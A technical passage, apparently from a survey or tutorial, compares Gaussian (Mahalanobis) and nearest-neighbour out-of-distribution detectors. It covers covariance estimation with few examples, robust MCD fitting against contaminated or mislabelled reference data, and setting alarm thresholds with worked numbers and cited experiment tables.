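When data are scarce, an engineer can trade some of the matrix's flexibility for stability. Shrinkage blends the estimated covariance with a simple matrix that has the same average variance in every direction:

$$\hat\Sigma_\alpha=(1-\alpha)\hat\Sigma+\alpha\,\frac{\mathrm{tr}(\hat\Sigma)}{D}\,I$$

Here $I$ is the identity matrix and $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1. At $\alpha=0$ the detector uses the raw estimate. At $\alpha=1$ it ranks inputs by Euclidean distance to the nearest mean.

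Suppose the average variance is 1 and $\alpha=0.1$. A direction with an estimated variance of 0.001 gets a new variance of about 0.1, so a deviation of 0.5 along it adds 2.5 to the squared distance instead of 250. A direction with an estimated variance of zero, which a pseudo-inverse would ignore, also gets a variance of 0.1 and so contributes to the distance. The matrix is invertible however few examples there are.

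Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf derived a formula for calculating $\alpha$ from the data so as to minimise the expected squared error of the covariance entries. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies it to a covariance matrix shared by all object classes. The $\alpha$ that gives the most accurate matrix may not give the best detection.

In *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023) tested shrinkage on chatbots, which often start with a handful of example sentences for each intent (what the user wants done). They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, on five or ten sentences per intent and repeated each experiment 20 times with new samples. The table gives the AUROC (%) for the plain covariance and for shrinkage with $\alpha=0.1$.

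| Dataset | Intents | Plain, 5 per intent | Shrunk, 5 per intent | Plain, 10 per intent | Shrunk, 10 per intent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse labels | 3 | 71.39 | 94.94 | 87.23 | 96.48 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 76.63 | 90.23 | 85.27 | 90.68 |
| ROSTD | 12 | 85.13 | 94.39 | 94.44 | 97.37 |
| CLINC150 | 150 | 94.34 | 94.84 | 96.07 | 96.05 |

Shrinkage helps most when the pooled sample is smallest. With five sentences per intent, coarse ROSTD has only 15 sentences in total, and shrinkage raises AUROC by more than 23 points. With ten per intent, CLINC150 has 1,500 sentences, and shrinkage makes no difference. The Ledoit-Wolf formula gave almost the same results as the fixed $\alpha$, and discarding all correlations did nearly as well.

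In a separate experiment, Talur and colleagues used a fixed network trained on five sentences per intent and changed only the number of sentences used to estimate the covariance. AUROC rose from 84.98% with 60 sentences to 98.92% with about 30,000, and most of the gain came within the first 400. The features from the small training set were therefore good enough, and the main problem was the covariance estimate. They did not test a kNN detector, so the results don't show which kind of detector is better at this sample size.

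CLINC150 also shows that the formulas shouldn't be applied too literally. With five sentences per intent, it has 750 examples for 768 dimensions. The earlier calculation predicts almost no separation in this case, yet the plain detector reached 94.34%. Perhaps fine-tuning concentrates the useful variation in a few directions. The calculation also assumes that the OOD shift is unrelated to the directions of the estimation error, which may not hold for real features.

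More classes help to estimate a shared covariance, but they also fill up the feature space. On CLINC150, going from 3 to 20 intents reduced the smallest distance between an OOD sentence and an intent's mean by 20%, and detection became harder even though the covariance estimate improved.

### Dropping directions

Another remedy is to use principal component analysis (PCA) to find the directions along which the features vary most, and to fit the Gaussian using only the first few. With 2,048 features, keeping 50 components reduces the covariance matrix from 2.1 million distinct entries to 1,275.

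*ReMaD* (2026) drops directions with small variance from the Mahalanobis distance, because dividing by a tiny variance magnifies noise. This risks missing far OOD inputs, which Kamoi and Kobayashi found often stand out in these directions. Shrinkage keeps these directions but reduces their weight, so it is the more cautious choice when the type of OOD input is not known in advance.

### Letting small classes borrow from large ones

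Shrinkage can also pull a class's own covariance towards the shared one. The hierarchical model that Linderman and colleagues fitted does this with a prior whose strength comes from the data. If the prior is worth $m$ examples, the estimate for a class with $N_c$ examples is roughly

$$\tilde\Sigma_c=\frac{m\,\hat\Sigma+N_c\,\hat\Sigma_c}{m+N_c}$$

With $m=1{,}000$, the shared matrix makes up 98% of the covariance estimate for a class of 20 examples, but only 17% for a class of 5,000. If the classes have similar covariances, the fitted $m$ becomes large and the model approaches the ordinary one with a shared covariance.

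Linderman and colleagues first tested this on simulated two-dimensional data with ten classes of 20 examples each. The hierarchical model clearly beat the relative Mahalanobis score when the class covariances differed a lot, but the advantage disappeared when they were similar. Estimating each class separately worked well only with many examples per class.

On ImageNet, with 768 features, the full hierarchical model did much worse on near OOD inputs than a model with one covariance shared by all classes. To test whether the number of dimensions was responsible, Linderman and colleagues reduced the features with PCA and repeated the test at several dimensions. The full model stopped improving at about 128 dimensions. The diagonal version, which ignores correlations between features, beat the shared-covariance model on near OOD inputs at every dimension tested.

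A single number for the prior's strength is probably too crude for a large covariance matrix, because it pulls the estimate toward the prior equally in every direction, even where the data alone would give a good estimate. The diagonal version can set a different strength for each feature. The hierarchical approach is therefore most promising when classes have unequal spreads and the dimension is modest, or when the engineer is willing to ignore correlations between features.

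### How fast non-parametric estimates improve

A non-parametric detector has no covariance matrix to estimate, but it pays for dimension in another way. In a kernel density estimate of width $h$ in $m$ dimensions, smoothing blurs a smooth density by an amount proportional to $h^2$. The random error is proportional to $1/\sqrt{nh^m}$, because only the examples within about $h$ of the input contribute. A smaller $h$ reduces the blur and increases the random error. Balancing the two gives

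$$h\propto n^{-1/(m+4)},\qquad \text{error}\propto n^{-2/(m+4)}$$

Halving the error of the kernel estimate in $m$ dimensions takes $2^{(m+4)/2}$ times as many examples. That is 8 times as many in 2 dimensions, 128 times in 10, and an infeasible $2^{258}$ times in 512. A correctly specified parametric model needs only 4 times as many in any fixed number of dimensions, because its error is proportional to $1/\sqrt n$.

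This is one form of the curse of dimensionality. *How to Overcome Curse-of-Dimensionality for Out-of-Distribution Detection?* (Ghosal, Sun and Li, 2024) illustrates it with 50,000 points spread evenly through a 2,048-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. A smaller cube that holds ten of the points needs sides of length 0.9958, so the neighbourhood extends across almost the whole space.

Distances between points also become more similar as the number of dimensions grows. Two random points from a standard Gaussian in 2,048 dimensions are about 64 apart, give or take 1, so a point's nearest neighbour is hardly nearer than any other point.

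Ghosal and colleagues prove a related result for kNN. They compare the average estimated density in the dense ID region with the average outside it, and show that this gap is at least the true gap minus an error term of order

$$\left(\frac kn\right)^{1/m}+\frac1{\sqrt k}$$

For $k=50$ and $n=50{,}000$, the first part is 0.03 in 2 dimensions, 0.5 in 10 and 0.99 in 512. The result is a lower bound, so kNN may do much better than the guarantee, even though the guarantee weakens as the dimension $m$ grows.

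### Why kNN can work with few examples anyway

Real features don't fill their space evenly. If ID features lie close to a curved surface with $m_0$ dimensions, the share of examples within a distance $r$ grows like $r^{m_0}$, whatever the length of the feature vector. The relevant dimension is then $m_0$, which may be far below 2,048. The kNN score benefits from this lower dimension and doesn't require an estimate of the surface.

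Detection also only requires ranking points by density, which is much easier than estimating the density accurately. With $m_0=10$, if one point's $k$-th neighbour is 20% farther away than another's, its estimated density is about six times lower ($1.2^{10}\approx6.2$). Each estimate could be wrong by a factor of two and the two points would still be in the right order.

Sun and colleagues tested how many examples kNN needs by keeping a random 1% of the ImageNet training images, about 13 per class. With the contrastively trained network, average FPR95 was 39.18%, compared with 38.47% for the full set. With the ordinary network, it was 54.32%, slightly better than the 54.68% for the full set.

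They reduced $k$ from 1,000 to 10 along with the sample, which helps explain the result. The ball around an input still holds the same share of the data, so its typical radius doesn't change, although the score becomes noisier. With $k=10$, the share of the data inside the ball varies by about 32% from one sample to another, but in ten effective dimensions the radius varies by only about 3%.

The experiment supports using a small reference set when the network has already been trained on a large dataset. The network learned its features from all 1.28 million images, so the experiment is weak evidence about a project that has only 12,800 images in total. Random sampling can also miss rare kinds of ID input. If the full dataset had 30 candlelit photographs, a 1% sample would have a 74% chance of containing none of them.

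To simplify the features, Ghosal and colleagues train the network to predict each class from only the features that contribute most to that class's output. Their method, Subspace Nearest Neighbor, then detects OOD inputs with an ordinary kNN search. For a DenseNet-101 trained on CIFAR-100, average FPR95 fell from 47.21% to 31.25%, and classification accuracy rose slightly, from 75.14% to 75.59%. The best setting used a quarter of the 342 features for each prediction. Using only 5% made detection worse because the network lost information that separates ID from OOD inputs.

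This method requires retraining the network, and it doesn't isolate the effect of dimension because the kNN search still uses the whole feature vector. Even choosing the features at random during training gave a lower FPR95 (42.21%) than ordinary training, so part of the benefit may come from training with missing features in general. The method also improved Gaussian detectors, lowering FPR95 with the Mahalanobis score from 44.55% to 34.68% on CIFAR-10 and from 56.93% to 55.05% on CIFAR-100.

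### Liver scans: many features and few examples

Medical imaging gives the clearest example of a covariance that nobody can estimate. In *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Woodland, Patel and colleagues (2024) studied networks that outline the liver in three-dimensional scans. They counted a scan as OOD if the network outlined the liver badly. This differs from defining OOD by unfamiliar classes, but it is useful for a hospital.

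For a network trained on 337 magnetic resonance (MRI) scans, the inverse covariance of the raw features took 2.6 hours to compute and 75.5 GB to store. The Mahalanobis distance averaged 1,203 for the training scans, 1.47 billion for new scans that the network handled well, and 1.52 billion for new scans that it handled badly. The detector could therefore tell new scans from training scans, but could not tell which new scans the network would handle badly.

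The table gives AUROC for both detectors on four networks, using raw features, features averaged over neighbouring positions (pooling) and features reduced by PCA.

| Network and training scans | Mahalanobis, raw | kNN, raw | Mahalanobis, pooled | kNN, pooled | Mahalanobis, PCA | kNN, PCA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin UNETR, 337 MRI | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| Swin UNETR, 371 MRI | 0.53 | 0.76 | 0.64 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
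| nnU-Net, 371 MRI | 0.69 | 0.96 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| nnU-Net, 2,840 CT | 0.41 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.54 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

On raw features, kNN outperformed the Mahalanobis detector every time, by 0.11 to 0.39. After PCA, the two were within 0.03 of each other. The large gap on raw features therefore seems to come from the covariance estimate, and is only weak evidence that the features are non-Gaussian. An earlier version of the study, *Dimensionality Reduction for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection in Medical Image Segmentation* (2023), found that two principal components were enough for the Mahalanobis detector to reach an AUROC of 90%.

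The choice of $k$ supports the same conclusion. For the network trained on 337 scans, the best value on raw features was 256, the largest that Woodland and colleagues tried. The distance to the 256th closest of 337 scans measures how far an input is from most of the data and depends little on local density, so the detector behaved much like a Euclidean distance from the centre.

The exact figures may be unreliable because Woodland and colleagues report the best setting for each method, judged by AUROC on the test scans themselves. One test set had only 27 scans. Another had 352, but the nnU-Net outlined only three of them well enough to count as ID, so the AUROCs of 0.96 to 0.98 on that set depend on those three scans. The network for computed tomography (CT) had by far the most training data and the worst results, which suggests that its features held little information about which scans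 it would outline badly.

### Memory and search time

For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, storing every training image's 2,048 features as 4-byte numbers takes about 10.5 GB. The 1,000 class means and one shared covariance matrix take about 25 MB, roughly 400 times less. A 1% sample for kNN takes 105 MB, which is small enough for most devices.

The Gaussian detector loses this advantage if each class has its own full covariance. A thousand matrices of that size take 16.8 GB, more than the complete set of features. Even with a shared covariance, the Gaussian detector needs more memory than kNN if there are fewer than 3,048 reference examples. The liver study is an extreme case, where kNN stores a few hundred scans and the Gaussian detector needs a 75.5 GB matrix.

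Running time depends heavily on the implementation. An exact kNN search through all of ImageNet takes about 2.6 billion multiplications per image. A Mahalanobis detector needs only about 6 million if it first transforms the features so that the shared covariance becomes the identity matrix, then measures ordinary distances to the means. Yet Sun and colleagues measured 28.3 milliseconds per image for the Gaussian detector SSD+ and 10.5 for kNN, both including the 7 milliseconds taken by the network itself. Code that repeats the full matrix product for each of the 1,000 classes would need about 4.2 billion multiplications, which could explain why SSD+ was slower. With the 1% sample, the kNN search added no measurable time.

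## Outliers and wrong labels in the reference data

So far, nearly every reference example has been an ID input with the right label, but real datasets usually contain some corrupted files, images from the wrong source or labelling mistakes. These errors harm Gaussian and kNN detectors in different ways, so the remedies differ.

### The same five bad values in two detectors

Suppose 95 of 100 reference values come from a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the other five are bad values at exactly 20. A single Gaussian fitted to all 100 has a mean of 1 and a variance of $0.95+0.05\times0.95\times20^2=19.95$, so its standard deviation is 4.47.

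A test value of 6 is six standard deviations from the centre of the genuine data, but only 1.12 of the fitted Gaussian's standard deviations from the fitted mean. With the usual limit of 1.96 standard deviations, the detector accepts values from about −7.8 to 9.8. It still flags 20, which is 4.25 standard deviations from the fitted mean.

A kNN detector makes the opposite mistakes. With $k=5$, the value 6 scores about 4.3, while 95% of genuine values score below about 0.4, so the detector flags it. But 20 scores 0 for every $k$ up to 5, because five reference examples have that value. At $k=6$ its score rises above 17, and the detector flags it too.

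The five bad values at 20 change the Gaussian detector's score for every input. With $k=5$, they harm kNN only near 20, where it wrongly accepts inputs from about 19.6 to 20.4.

A threshold set on clean calibration data would mostly fix the Gaussian detector in one dimension, narrowing the accepted range to between −1.65 and 3.65, but it can't do so in many dimensions. Suppose the genuine features have 512 independent dimensions with variance 1, and 5% of the reference vectors lie at 20 along the first dimension but look normal along the others. An OOD input at 20 along the first dimension should add 400 to the squared distance. With the inflated variance it adds only 18, while the squared distances of ID inputs have a standard deviation of about 32. Even with a perfectly calibrated threshold, FPR95 is about 87%, compared with practically zero for a clean reference set.

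Outliers in the reference data can distort the estimated mean and covariance so much that the Mahalanobis distance no longer reveals them, which statisticians call masking. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the reference examples lies at a single distant point, the squared Mahalanobis distance from the fitted mean to that point can't exceed $(1-\varepsilon)/\varepsilon$, however far away it is. For a 5% share, the limit is 19, or 4.36 standard deviations. In one dimension, once the share passes about 21%, the limit falls below 1.96 standard deviations, and a detector with that threshold accepts the outliers.

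*Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions* (Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw, 2017) gives a real example with 13 chemical measurements on 59 Italian wines. The ordinary Mahalanobis distance flagged none of the wines as outliers, while a robust version clearly separated seven from the rest.

### The minimum covariance determinant

The robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant (MCD), which fits the Gaussian to the most compact part of the data:

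1. Choose a number $h$ between half of the $n$ examples and all of them.
2. Among all subsets of $h$ examples, find the one whose covariance matrix has the smallest determinant. The determinant measures how much volume the data spread over.
3. Take the mean and covariance of that subset.
4. Multiply the covariance by a correction factor, because leaving out the outer examples makes the spread look too small.

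For $p$ features and $\alpha=h/n$, the correction factor is

$$c_0=\frac{\alpha}{F_{p+2}(q_\alpha)}$$

where $q_\alpha$ is the value that a chi-square variable with $p$ degrees of freedom stays below with probability $\alpha$, and $F_{p+2}$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $p+2$ degrees of freedom.

With $h=75$ in the example, the selected subset consists of the 75 most central genuine values and has a variance of about 0.42. Any subset that includes all five values at 20 has a variance of at least about 24. After the variance is multiplied by the correction factor of 2.71, the standard deviation is 1.07. The value 6 is now 5.6 standard deviations from the mean, so the detector flags it.

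A final reweighting step recovers some of the discarded data. It keeps every example within the 97.5% chi-square limit, here 2.24 standard deviations, and refits the Gaussian. This drops the five bad values and usually one or two genuine ones, and the resulting standard deviation is about 1.02.

Checking every subset is impossible for realistic data, so software uses an approximation called FastMCD. It fits a Gaussian to $p+1$ random examples, keeps the $h$ examples nearest to that fit, refits to those and repeats. Hubert and colleagues explain that the determinant can never rise between rounds. The procedure can still settle on a poor subset, so FastMCD tries many random starts and keeps the best result. Starts without bad examples become rare as the number of features grows. If 10% of the examples are bad, a random start avoids them all about once in 215 tries with 50 features, and practically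 never with 512.

The breakdown point is the smallest share of examples that someone would have to replace to make an estimate useless. One sufficiently extreme example can ruin an ordinary mean or covariance. For the MCD, if the examples have no special alignment, the breakdown point is

$$\frac{\min(n-h+1,\;h-p)}{n}$$

With 100 values in one dimension, the breakdown point is 26% for $h=75$ and 50% for $h=51$. Below the breakdown point, the estimates are guaranteed only to stay within bounds, so a detector can perform badly even when the share of outliers is well below it.

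A smaller $h$ protects against more outliers but leaves more good data unused. Hubert and colleagues report that, for clean Gaussian data with ten features, MCD variance estimates with $h$ at half the data are only 20.5% as efficient as the ordinary ones, so they need about five times as many examples for the same precision. With $h$ at three quarters of the data, efficiency is 45.9%. Reweighting raises the efficiency at half the data to 82%.

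The MCD also needs more than twice as many examples as features ($n>2p$), and the recommended number is more than five times as many ($n>5p$). With 512 features and a separate covariance for each class, the recommendation comes to more than 2,560 examples per class, which CIFAR-10 has but CIFAR-100 doesn't. With fewer examples, one can reduce the number of features first or use a regularised MCD, which keeps the matrix invertible, as shrinkage does.

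### When only single entries are bad

The ordinary MCD keeps or discards whole examples, which wastes good data if a faulty sensor corrupts only one measurement. It can also fail outright when examples have many features. If 1% of entries are bad, independently of one another, about 39% of examples with 50 features contain at least one bad entry. With 512 features, over 99% do, so clean examples are no longer a majority.

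Raymaekers and Rousseeuw (2023), in *The Cellwise Minimum Covariance Determinant Estimator*, solve this by flagging individual entries, or cells. Their method minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(\ln|\Sigma_i|+p_i\ln 2\pi+d_i\big)+\sum_{j=1}^{p}q_j m_j$$

For example $i$, $p_i$ is the number of entries kept, $\Sigma_i$ is the part of the covariance matrix for those entries, and $d_i$ is the squared Mahalanobis distance over them. The second sum adds a penalty $q_j$ for each of the $m_j$ entries flagged in feature $j$, which limits how much good data the method discards. In effect, the method flags an entry that differs too much from the value predicted from the example's other entries.

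The method must keep at least $h$ entries of every feature, and Raymaekers and Rousseeuw require $h$ to be at least 75% of $n$. If it kept only half, two features might have no examples in common, making their covariance impossible to estimate. With $h$ at 75%, the mean and covariance stay bounded if at most a quarter of the entries in each feature are bad. The recommended minimum is again five examples per feature.

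This method works better on sensor readings and tables than on most network features. A network computes every feature from the whole input, so corrupting an image is likely to change many entries at once. Rotating the features also destroys the structure the method relies on. In four dimensions, a rotation can turn the point $(10,0,0,0)$, which has one bad entry, into $(5,5,5,5)$, which has four.

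### Robust distances on network features

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) ran the most detailed test on network features. They studied networks that play six Atari games by choosing an action for each screen. They reduced the features to 50 dimensions with PCA and fitted a separate Gaussian to the screens for each action, once with the ordinary mean and covariance and once with the MCD.

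The reference data contained 0%, 1% or 10% outliers of the same type as those in the test data. The outliers were screens with random noise, screens altered to fool the network, or screens from other games. Half of the test screens were outliers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The threshold was the 95% chi-square limit. The table gives the published accuracies in per cent, averaged over all games and outlier strengths.

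| Outliers | Ordinary, 0% | MCD, 0% | Ordinary, 1% | MCD, 1% | Ordinary, 10% | MCD, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screens from other games | 58 | 87 | 52 | 71 | 50 | 55 |
| Random noise | 60 | 82 | 56 | 80 | 50 | 61 |
| Altered to fool the network | 96 | 95 | 94 | 95 | 76 | 94 |

The MCD helped most against altered screens, where 10% contamination lowered the ordinary detector's accuracy by 20 points and the robust detector's by about one point. At 10% contamination, the robust detector also failed in most cases against screens from other games. On Breakout, with Asterix screens as the outliers, its accuracy fell from 87.9% with clean reference data to 48.3% with 1% contamination and 43.5% with 10%.

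These failures occurred far below the MCD's breakdown point, possibly because the outliers were concentrated in a few action classes. Suppose an action accounts for 15% of the genuine screens and the network assigns every outlier to it. With 10% contamination overall, outliers make up about 43% of that class. Since the detector uses the distance to the nearest class, one badly fitted class is enough for it to accept outliers.

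The robust detector also had a large advantage with clean data, where there were no added outliers to resist. The robust fit probably gave a tighter covariance, so more outliers exceeded the fixed limit. Calibrating the ordinary detector's threshold might have closed part of the gap, but we can't tell how much from accuracy at a single threshold. The fixed limit wasn't reliable for the robust detector either. Its 43.5% accuracy on Breakout means it flagged at least 13% of the normal screens, when it should have flagged 5%.

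In a second experiment, where the detector had to work while the network was still learning, Zhang, Sun and colleagues found that the ordinary distance on all 512 features sometimes beat the robust distance on 50. They had needed PCA because the MCD is slow in high dimensions, and they suggest that it removed useful information.

A newer framework shares information between classes in both the casewise MCD, which discards whole examples, and the cellwise MCD. Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Detection Framework for AI-Related Content and Artifacts*, split each class covariance into a part common to all classes and a part specific to the class. They prove that the estimates stay bounded until the share of bad examples in some class $c$ reaches at least the smallest value of $(n_c-h_c+1)/n_c$ over all classes. Too many bad examples in one class can therefore void the guarantee,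 even if the other classes are clean.

The framework was tested on telling human-written answers from answers by language models, using RoBERTa features. The casewise version reached an AUROC of 0.969 on text from GPT-5.4. On text from GPT-5.4 mini, it reached 0.951 and the cellwise version 0.945. These scores show that a robust Gaussian detector can work on language features. They don't show that robustness was the reason, because the test had no artificially contaminated reference sets and its baselines didn't include a Mahalanobis detector with an ordinary covariance.

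The cellwise version was also at a disadvantage because the framework reduces the features with a random projection before estimating the covariance, which spreads a single bad entry over all the projected features.

### Wrong labels

A wrong label can damage a Gaussian detector even when the image is genuine. In the earlier example of two clusters at 0 and 10, each with standard deviation 1, swapping 10% of the labels gives the class at 0 a mean of 1 and a variance of $1+0.1\times0.9\times10^2=10$. The point 5, in the empty region between the clusters, was five standard deviations from the nearest class and is now 1.26 away. A kNN detector that ignores labels gives the same scores as before.

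In practice, wrong labels also change the features, because the network learns from them. In *A noisy elephant in the room*, Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024) measured both effects together. They trained 396 classifiers with clean or noisy labels and applied 20 detectors to each. The noisy labels for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 came from human annotators, and those for Clothing1M, a set of clothing photographs, came from shopping websites. Three people labelled each CIFAR-10 image, and the share of wrong labels is 9% with the majority vote, 17% with one label picked at random and 40% with the worst of the three.

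The table gives the median AUROC, in per cent, over seven OOD datasets. The last column is a baseline that uses the highest class probability.

| Training labels | Wrong labels | Mahalanobis | Relative Mahalanobis | kNN | Class probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0% | 96.07 | 92.92 | 93.63 | 91.34 |
| CIFAR-10, majority vote | 9% | 87.93 | 89.38 | 90.07 | 85.19 |
| CIFAR-10, random label | 17% | 92.37 | 89.07 | 87.74 | 85.13 |
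| CIFAR-10, worst label | 40% | 86.74 | 84.03 | 86.30 | 82.48 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 0% | 80.07 | 82.14 | 84.16 | 80.51 |
| CIFAR-100, 20 broad classes | 26% | 78.89 | 75.93 | 74.40 | 70.42 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 0% | 80.10 | 83.28 | 83.29 | 79.85 |
| CIFAR-100, 100 classes | 40% | 74.96 | 76.00 | 75.67 | 70.92 |
| Clothing1M | 0% | 87.12 | 75.81 | 85.32 | 77.57 |
| Clothing1M | 38% | 90.98 | 71.43 | 85.50 | 66.02 |

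Wrong labels reduced performance by an average of 3.9 points for the Mahalanobis detector, 5.7 for kNN and 8.6 for the class-probability baseline across the six noisy sets. The kNN score doesn't use labels, so most of its drop presumably comes from worse features.

The Mahalanobis detector lost less than kNN, which may seem surprising given the damage in the two-cluster example. This may be because swapped labels inflate the shared covariance only along directions that separate the class means. Ten classes have at most nine such directions, out of 512 features in a ResNet-18. The test sets were mostly far OOD, such as handwritten digits and satellite images, and Kamoi and Kobayashi found much of the far OOD signal in other directions. Detection could therefore suffer more on near OOD inputs.

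Small differences in the table deserve little weight. Each figure comes from the best of 18 classifiers. The Mahalanobis detector also did better with 17% wrong labels than with 9%, so something other than the amount of label noise changed the results by several points.

Label noise also makes the classifier misclassify more ID images, and many detectors confuse those images with OOD inputs. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues measured how well each detector separated misclassified ID images from OOD ones. The Mahalanobis detector was one of four with a median AUROC of at least 0.6. All the others, including kNN, had medians of 0.55 or lower.

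They also compared fitting the Gaussians on noisy training labels with fitting them on a smaller validation set with clean labels. The noisy training set worked better for both Mahalanobis scores, even when over 30% of its labels were wrong. But the CIFAR validation sets had only 1,000 images, about two per feature for a ResNet-18, which is too few to estimate a stable covariance. The result is a reason not to discard most of the data to get clean labels, but correcting the labels of the full training set could still help.

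Stopping training early, at the best validation accuracy, improved OOD detection for almost all the methods. Networks tend to memorise wrong labels late in training, so early stopping is an easy precaution for anyone who can still change the training run.

All of these experiments used images from the known classes, so none of them tested a reference set that contained OOD images.

### Protecting a nearest-neighbour detector

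The simplest way to protect kNN from contaminated reference data is to use a larger $k$. *ARES* (Goodge et al., 2022) tested this on handwritten digits with a detector that compares each input with its nearest neighbours. Contamination made detection worse overall, but the largest neighbourhood tested, 500 examples, gave the best results at most contamination levels. The detector's score combines local density with how well a network reconstructs the input, so the best $k$ may differ for a plain kNN distance.

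A larger $k$ works only if it exceeds the number of bad examples in any one cluster. If 5% of 50,000 examples lie in one bad cluster, $k$ has to exceed 2,500. For CIFAR-10, Sun and colleagues chose $k=50$, which is 0.1% of the training images, so 50 near-identical bad images are enough to make similar inputs look normal. Collecting more data from the same contaminated source doesn't help, because the cluster grows with the dataset.

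Raising $k$ that far also makes the detector reject rare but genuine inputs, such as the candlelit food photographs. If the reference set holds 30 of those and 30 selfies, and the two groups are equally compact and isolated, the detector can't accept one group and flag the other at any value of $k$.

Before building the detector, the engineer can trim the reference data by scoring each example against the others and discarding those with the highest scores. The choice of $k$ matters here too. Each of the five values at 20 has four others identical to it, so with $k=4$ they all score 0, and trimming 5% of the data would remove genuine values from the tails instead. With $k=5$ they score more than 17 and are removed first.

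Detectors for factory inspection, for example, store features of small image patches from photographs of normal products and compare each new patch with its nearest stored one. With $k=1$, a single stored patch from a defective product can make the detector miss the same defect later. SoftPatch, a method described in *TailedCore* (2025), computes each patch's local outlier factor (LOF) and removes the 15% of patches with the highest values. When some products had only a few photographs, this also removed most of their patches.

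The method used to shrink the reference set can increase its share of bad examples. Many inspection systems use greedy coreset sampling, which repeatedly adds the example farthest from those already chosen. If the first choice in the 100-value example is near 0, the second is 20, so half of a two-example set is bad. Chae, Wang and Qin (2026) found in *What Memory Composition Does Not Tell Us About Anomaly Detection* that samplers designed to cover the whole feature space strongly over-represented scattered bad examples. Random sampling keeps the share of bad examples about the same on average.

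Chae and colleagues also tested a filter that checks whether other images contain similar features. It cut contamination of the stored set to almost zero and improved defect detection in all 12 comparisons. But when they varied how much data the filter kept, detection kept improving as they kept more, even though contamination rose. The extra genuine examples presumably helped more than the bad ones hurt, so the filter should be tuned for detection on checked examples rather than for the lowest possible contamination.

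A third option is a local density ratio, such as LOF. It shrinks the accepted region around a tight cluster of bad points, because even a small distance from the cluster is large compared with the distances inside it. *REB* (2023) also accounts for local density, by recording the average distance from each stored feature to its neighbours.

Near an isolated bad example, however, a ratio with a small $k$ can make an outlier look normal. Suppose the genuine values end at 2.5 and a single bad one lies at 6. With $k=1$, a test value of 6.5 is 0.5 from its nearest neighbour, whose nearest neighbour is 3.5 away. The ratio is only 0.14, so 6.5 looks very normal. A larger $k$ brings genuine examples into the comparison and raises the ratio. None of these remedies helps with an input in the middle of a large bad cluster.

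### Telling a heavy tail from contamination

Trimming and robust fitting help only if the extreme examples don't belong to the ID data. If they do, removing them makes the detector reject genuine inputs. Suppose a feature follows a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom, which is bell-shaped but has heavy tails. A reweighted MCD with $h$ at 75% of the data gives a standard deviation of about 1.13 instead of the true 1.73. With a limit of 1.96 standard deviations, the detector flags about 11% of ID inputs, compared with 4% for the ordinary fit.

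The shape of the data is a first clue to whether extreme values come from a heavy tail or from contamination. A heavy tail usually thins out gradually, so a quantile plot bends smoothly away from the diagonal, and the tail often appears in many classes and directions. Contamination is more likely to leave a gap, like the one between 2.5 and 20 in the example, or to affect only one class. Neither pattern is proof, because a rare genuine group can form a separate cluster and assorted bad images can look like a smooth tail.

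An engineer therefore has to look at the inputs themselves. One can rank the reference examples by their robust distance, or by their kNN score at several values of $k$, and inspect the most extreme ones along with their labels, sources and dates. A hundred blank images from one broken camera are contamination, but a hundred sharp photographs of an unusual dish belong in a food classifier's reference set, and the remedy is to collect more of them or give them their own cluster.

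When inspection is difficult, as with sensor readings, a fresh sample from a trusted source can show whether the unusual values are genuine. If 5% of genuine inputs had values around 20, the chance of finding none in 100 new, verified readings would be only 0.6%, so their absence would be strong evidence that the five values at 20 came from a fault. If values around 20 appeared again at a similar rate, they would belong to the ID data, and the engineer should keep them and choose a detector that can represent them.

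## Setting the alarm threshold and checking its error rate

A detector needs a threshold $\lambda$ to turn its scores into alarms. Engineers usually start from a target false-alarm rate $\alpha$, the share of ID inputs that the detector may wrongly flag, often 5%. With a Gaussian detector, they can calculate $\lambda$ from the fitted model or estimate it from the scores of held-out ID examples. With a kNN detector, they can only estimate it from held-out scores, because the detector has no model of how its scores are distributed.

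### The chi-square limit

Rippel, Mertens and Merhof (2020), in *Modeling the Distribution of Normal Data in Pre-Trained Deep Features*, used the chi-square distribution that squared Mahalanobis distances follow under a Gaussian model to set the threshold of a detector for defects in product photographs. For a squared distance in $D$ dimensions, the threshold is

$$\lambda=F_D^{-1}(1-\alpha)$$

where $F_D$ is the cumulative chi-square distribution with $D$ degrees of freedom. This needs no calibration data, so every ID example can go into fitting the Gaussian. It also gives a threshold for very low targets, such as 0.1%, which would otherwise take about a thousand held-out examples.

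The false-alarm rate at a given threshold depends on how well the Gaussian model fits the features. Estimating the covariance from a small sample inflates the distances of new inputs, and features that aren't Gaussian can also produce larger distances than the model predicts. Suppose eight features follow a heavy-tailed multivariate Student's t distribution with five degrees of freedom, and the detector uses the true mean and covariance. The 5% chi-square limit then flags about 11% of ID inputs, and the 0.1% limit flags 3.9%, which is 39 times the target.

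*Calibration of robust covariance estimation under heavy tails* (Cerioli, Perrotta and Torti, 2026) gives simulated cutoffs for robust distances on heavy-tailed data with 50 to 500 examples and two to eight features. The accompanying code extends to other sizes but still assumes a t distribution, and the engineer has to supply the degrees of freedom.

A quantile plot of squared distances against the chi-square distribution shows whether a threshold based on that distribution is credible. *Gaussian Latent Representations for Uncertainty Estimation using Mahalanobis Distance in Deep Classifiers* (2023) reports that a training method designed to produce Gaussian features more than halved the average gap between the observed and chi-square quantiles, compared with an ordinary classifier. That comparison used training examples, but held-out examples make a better check because training distances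 don't show the inflation that comes from fitting the Gaussian to a small sample.

### A threshold from held-out scores

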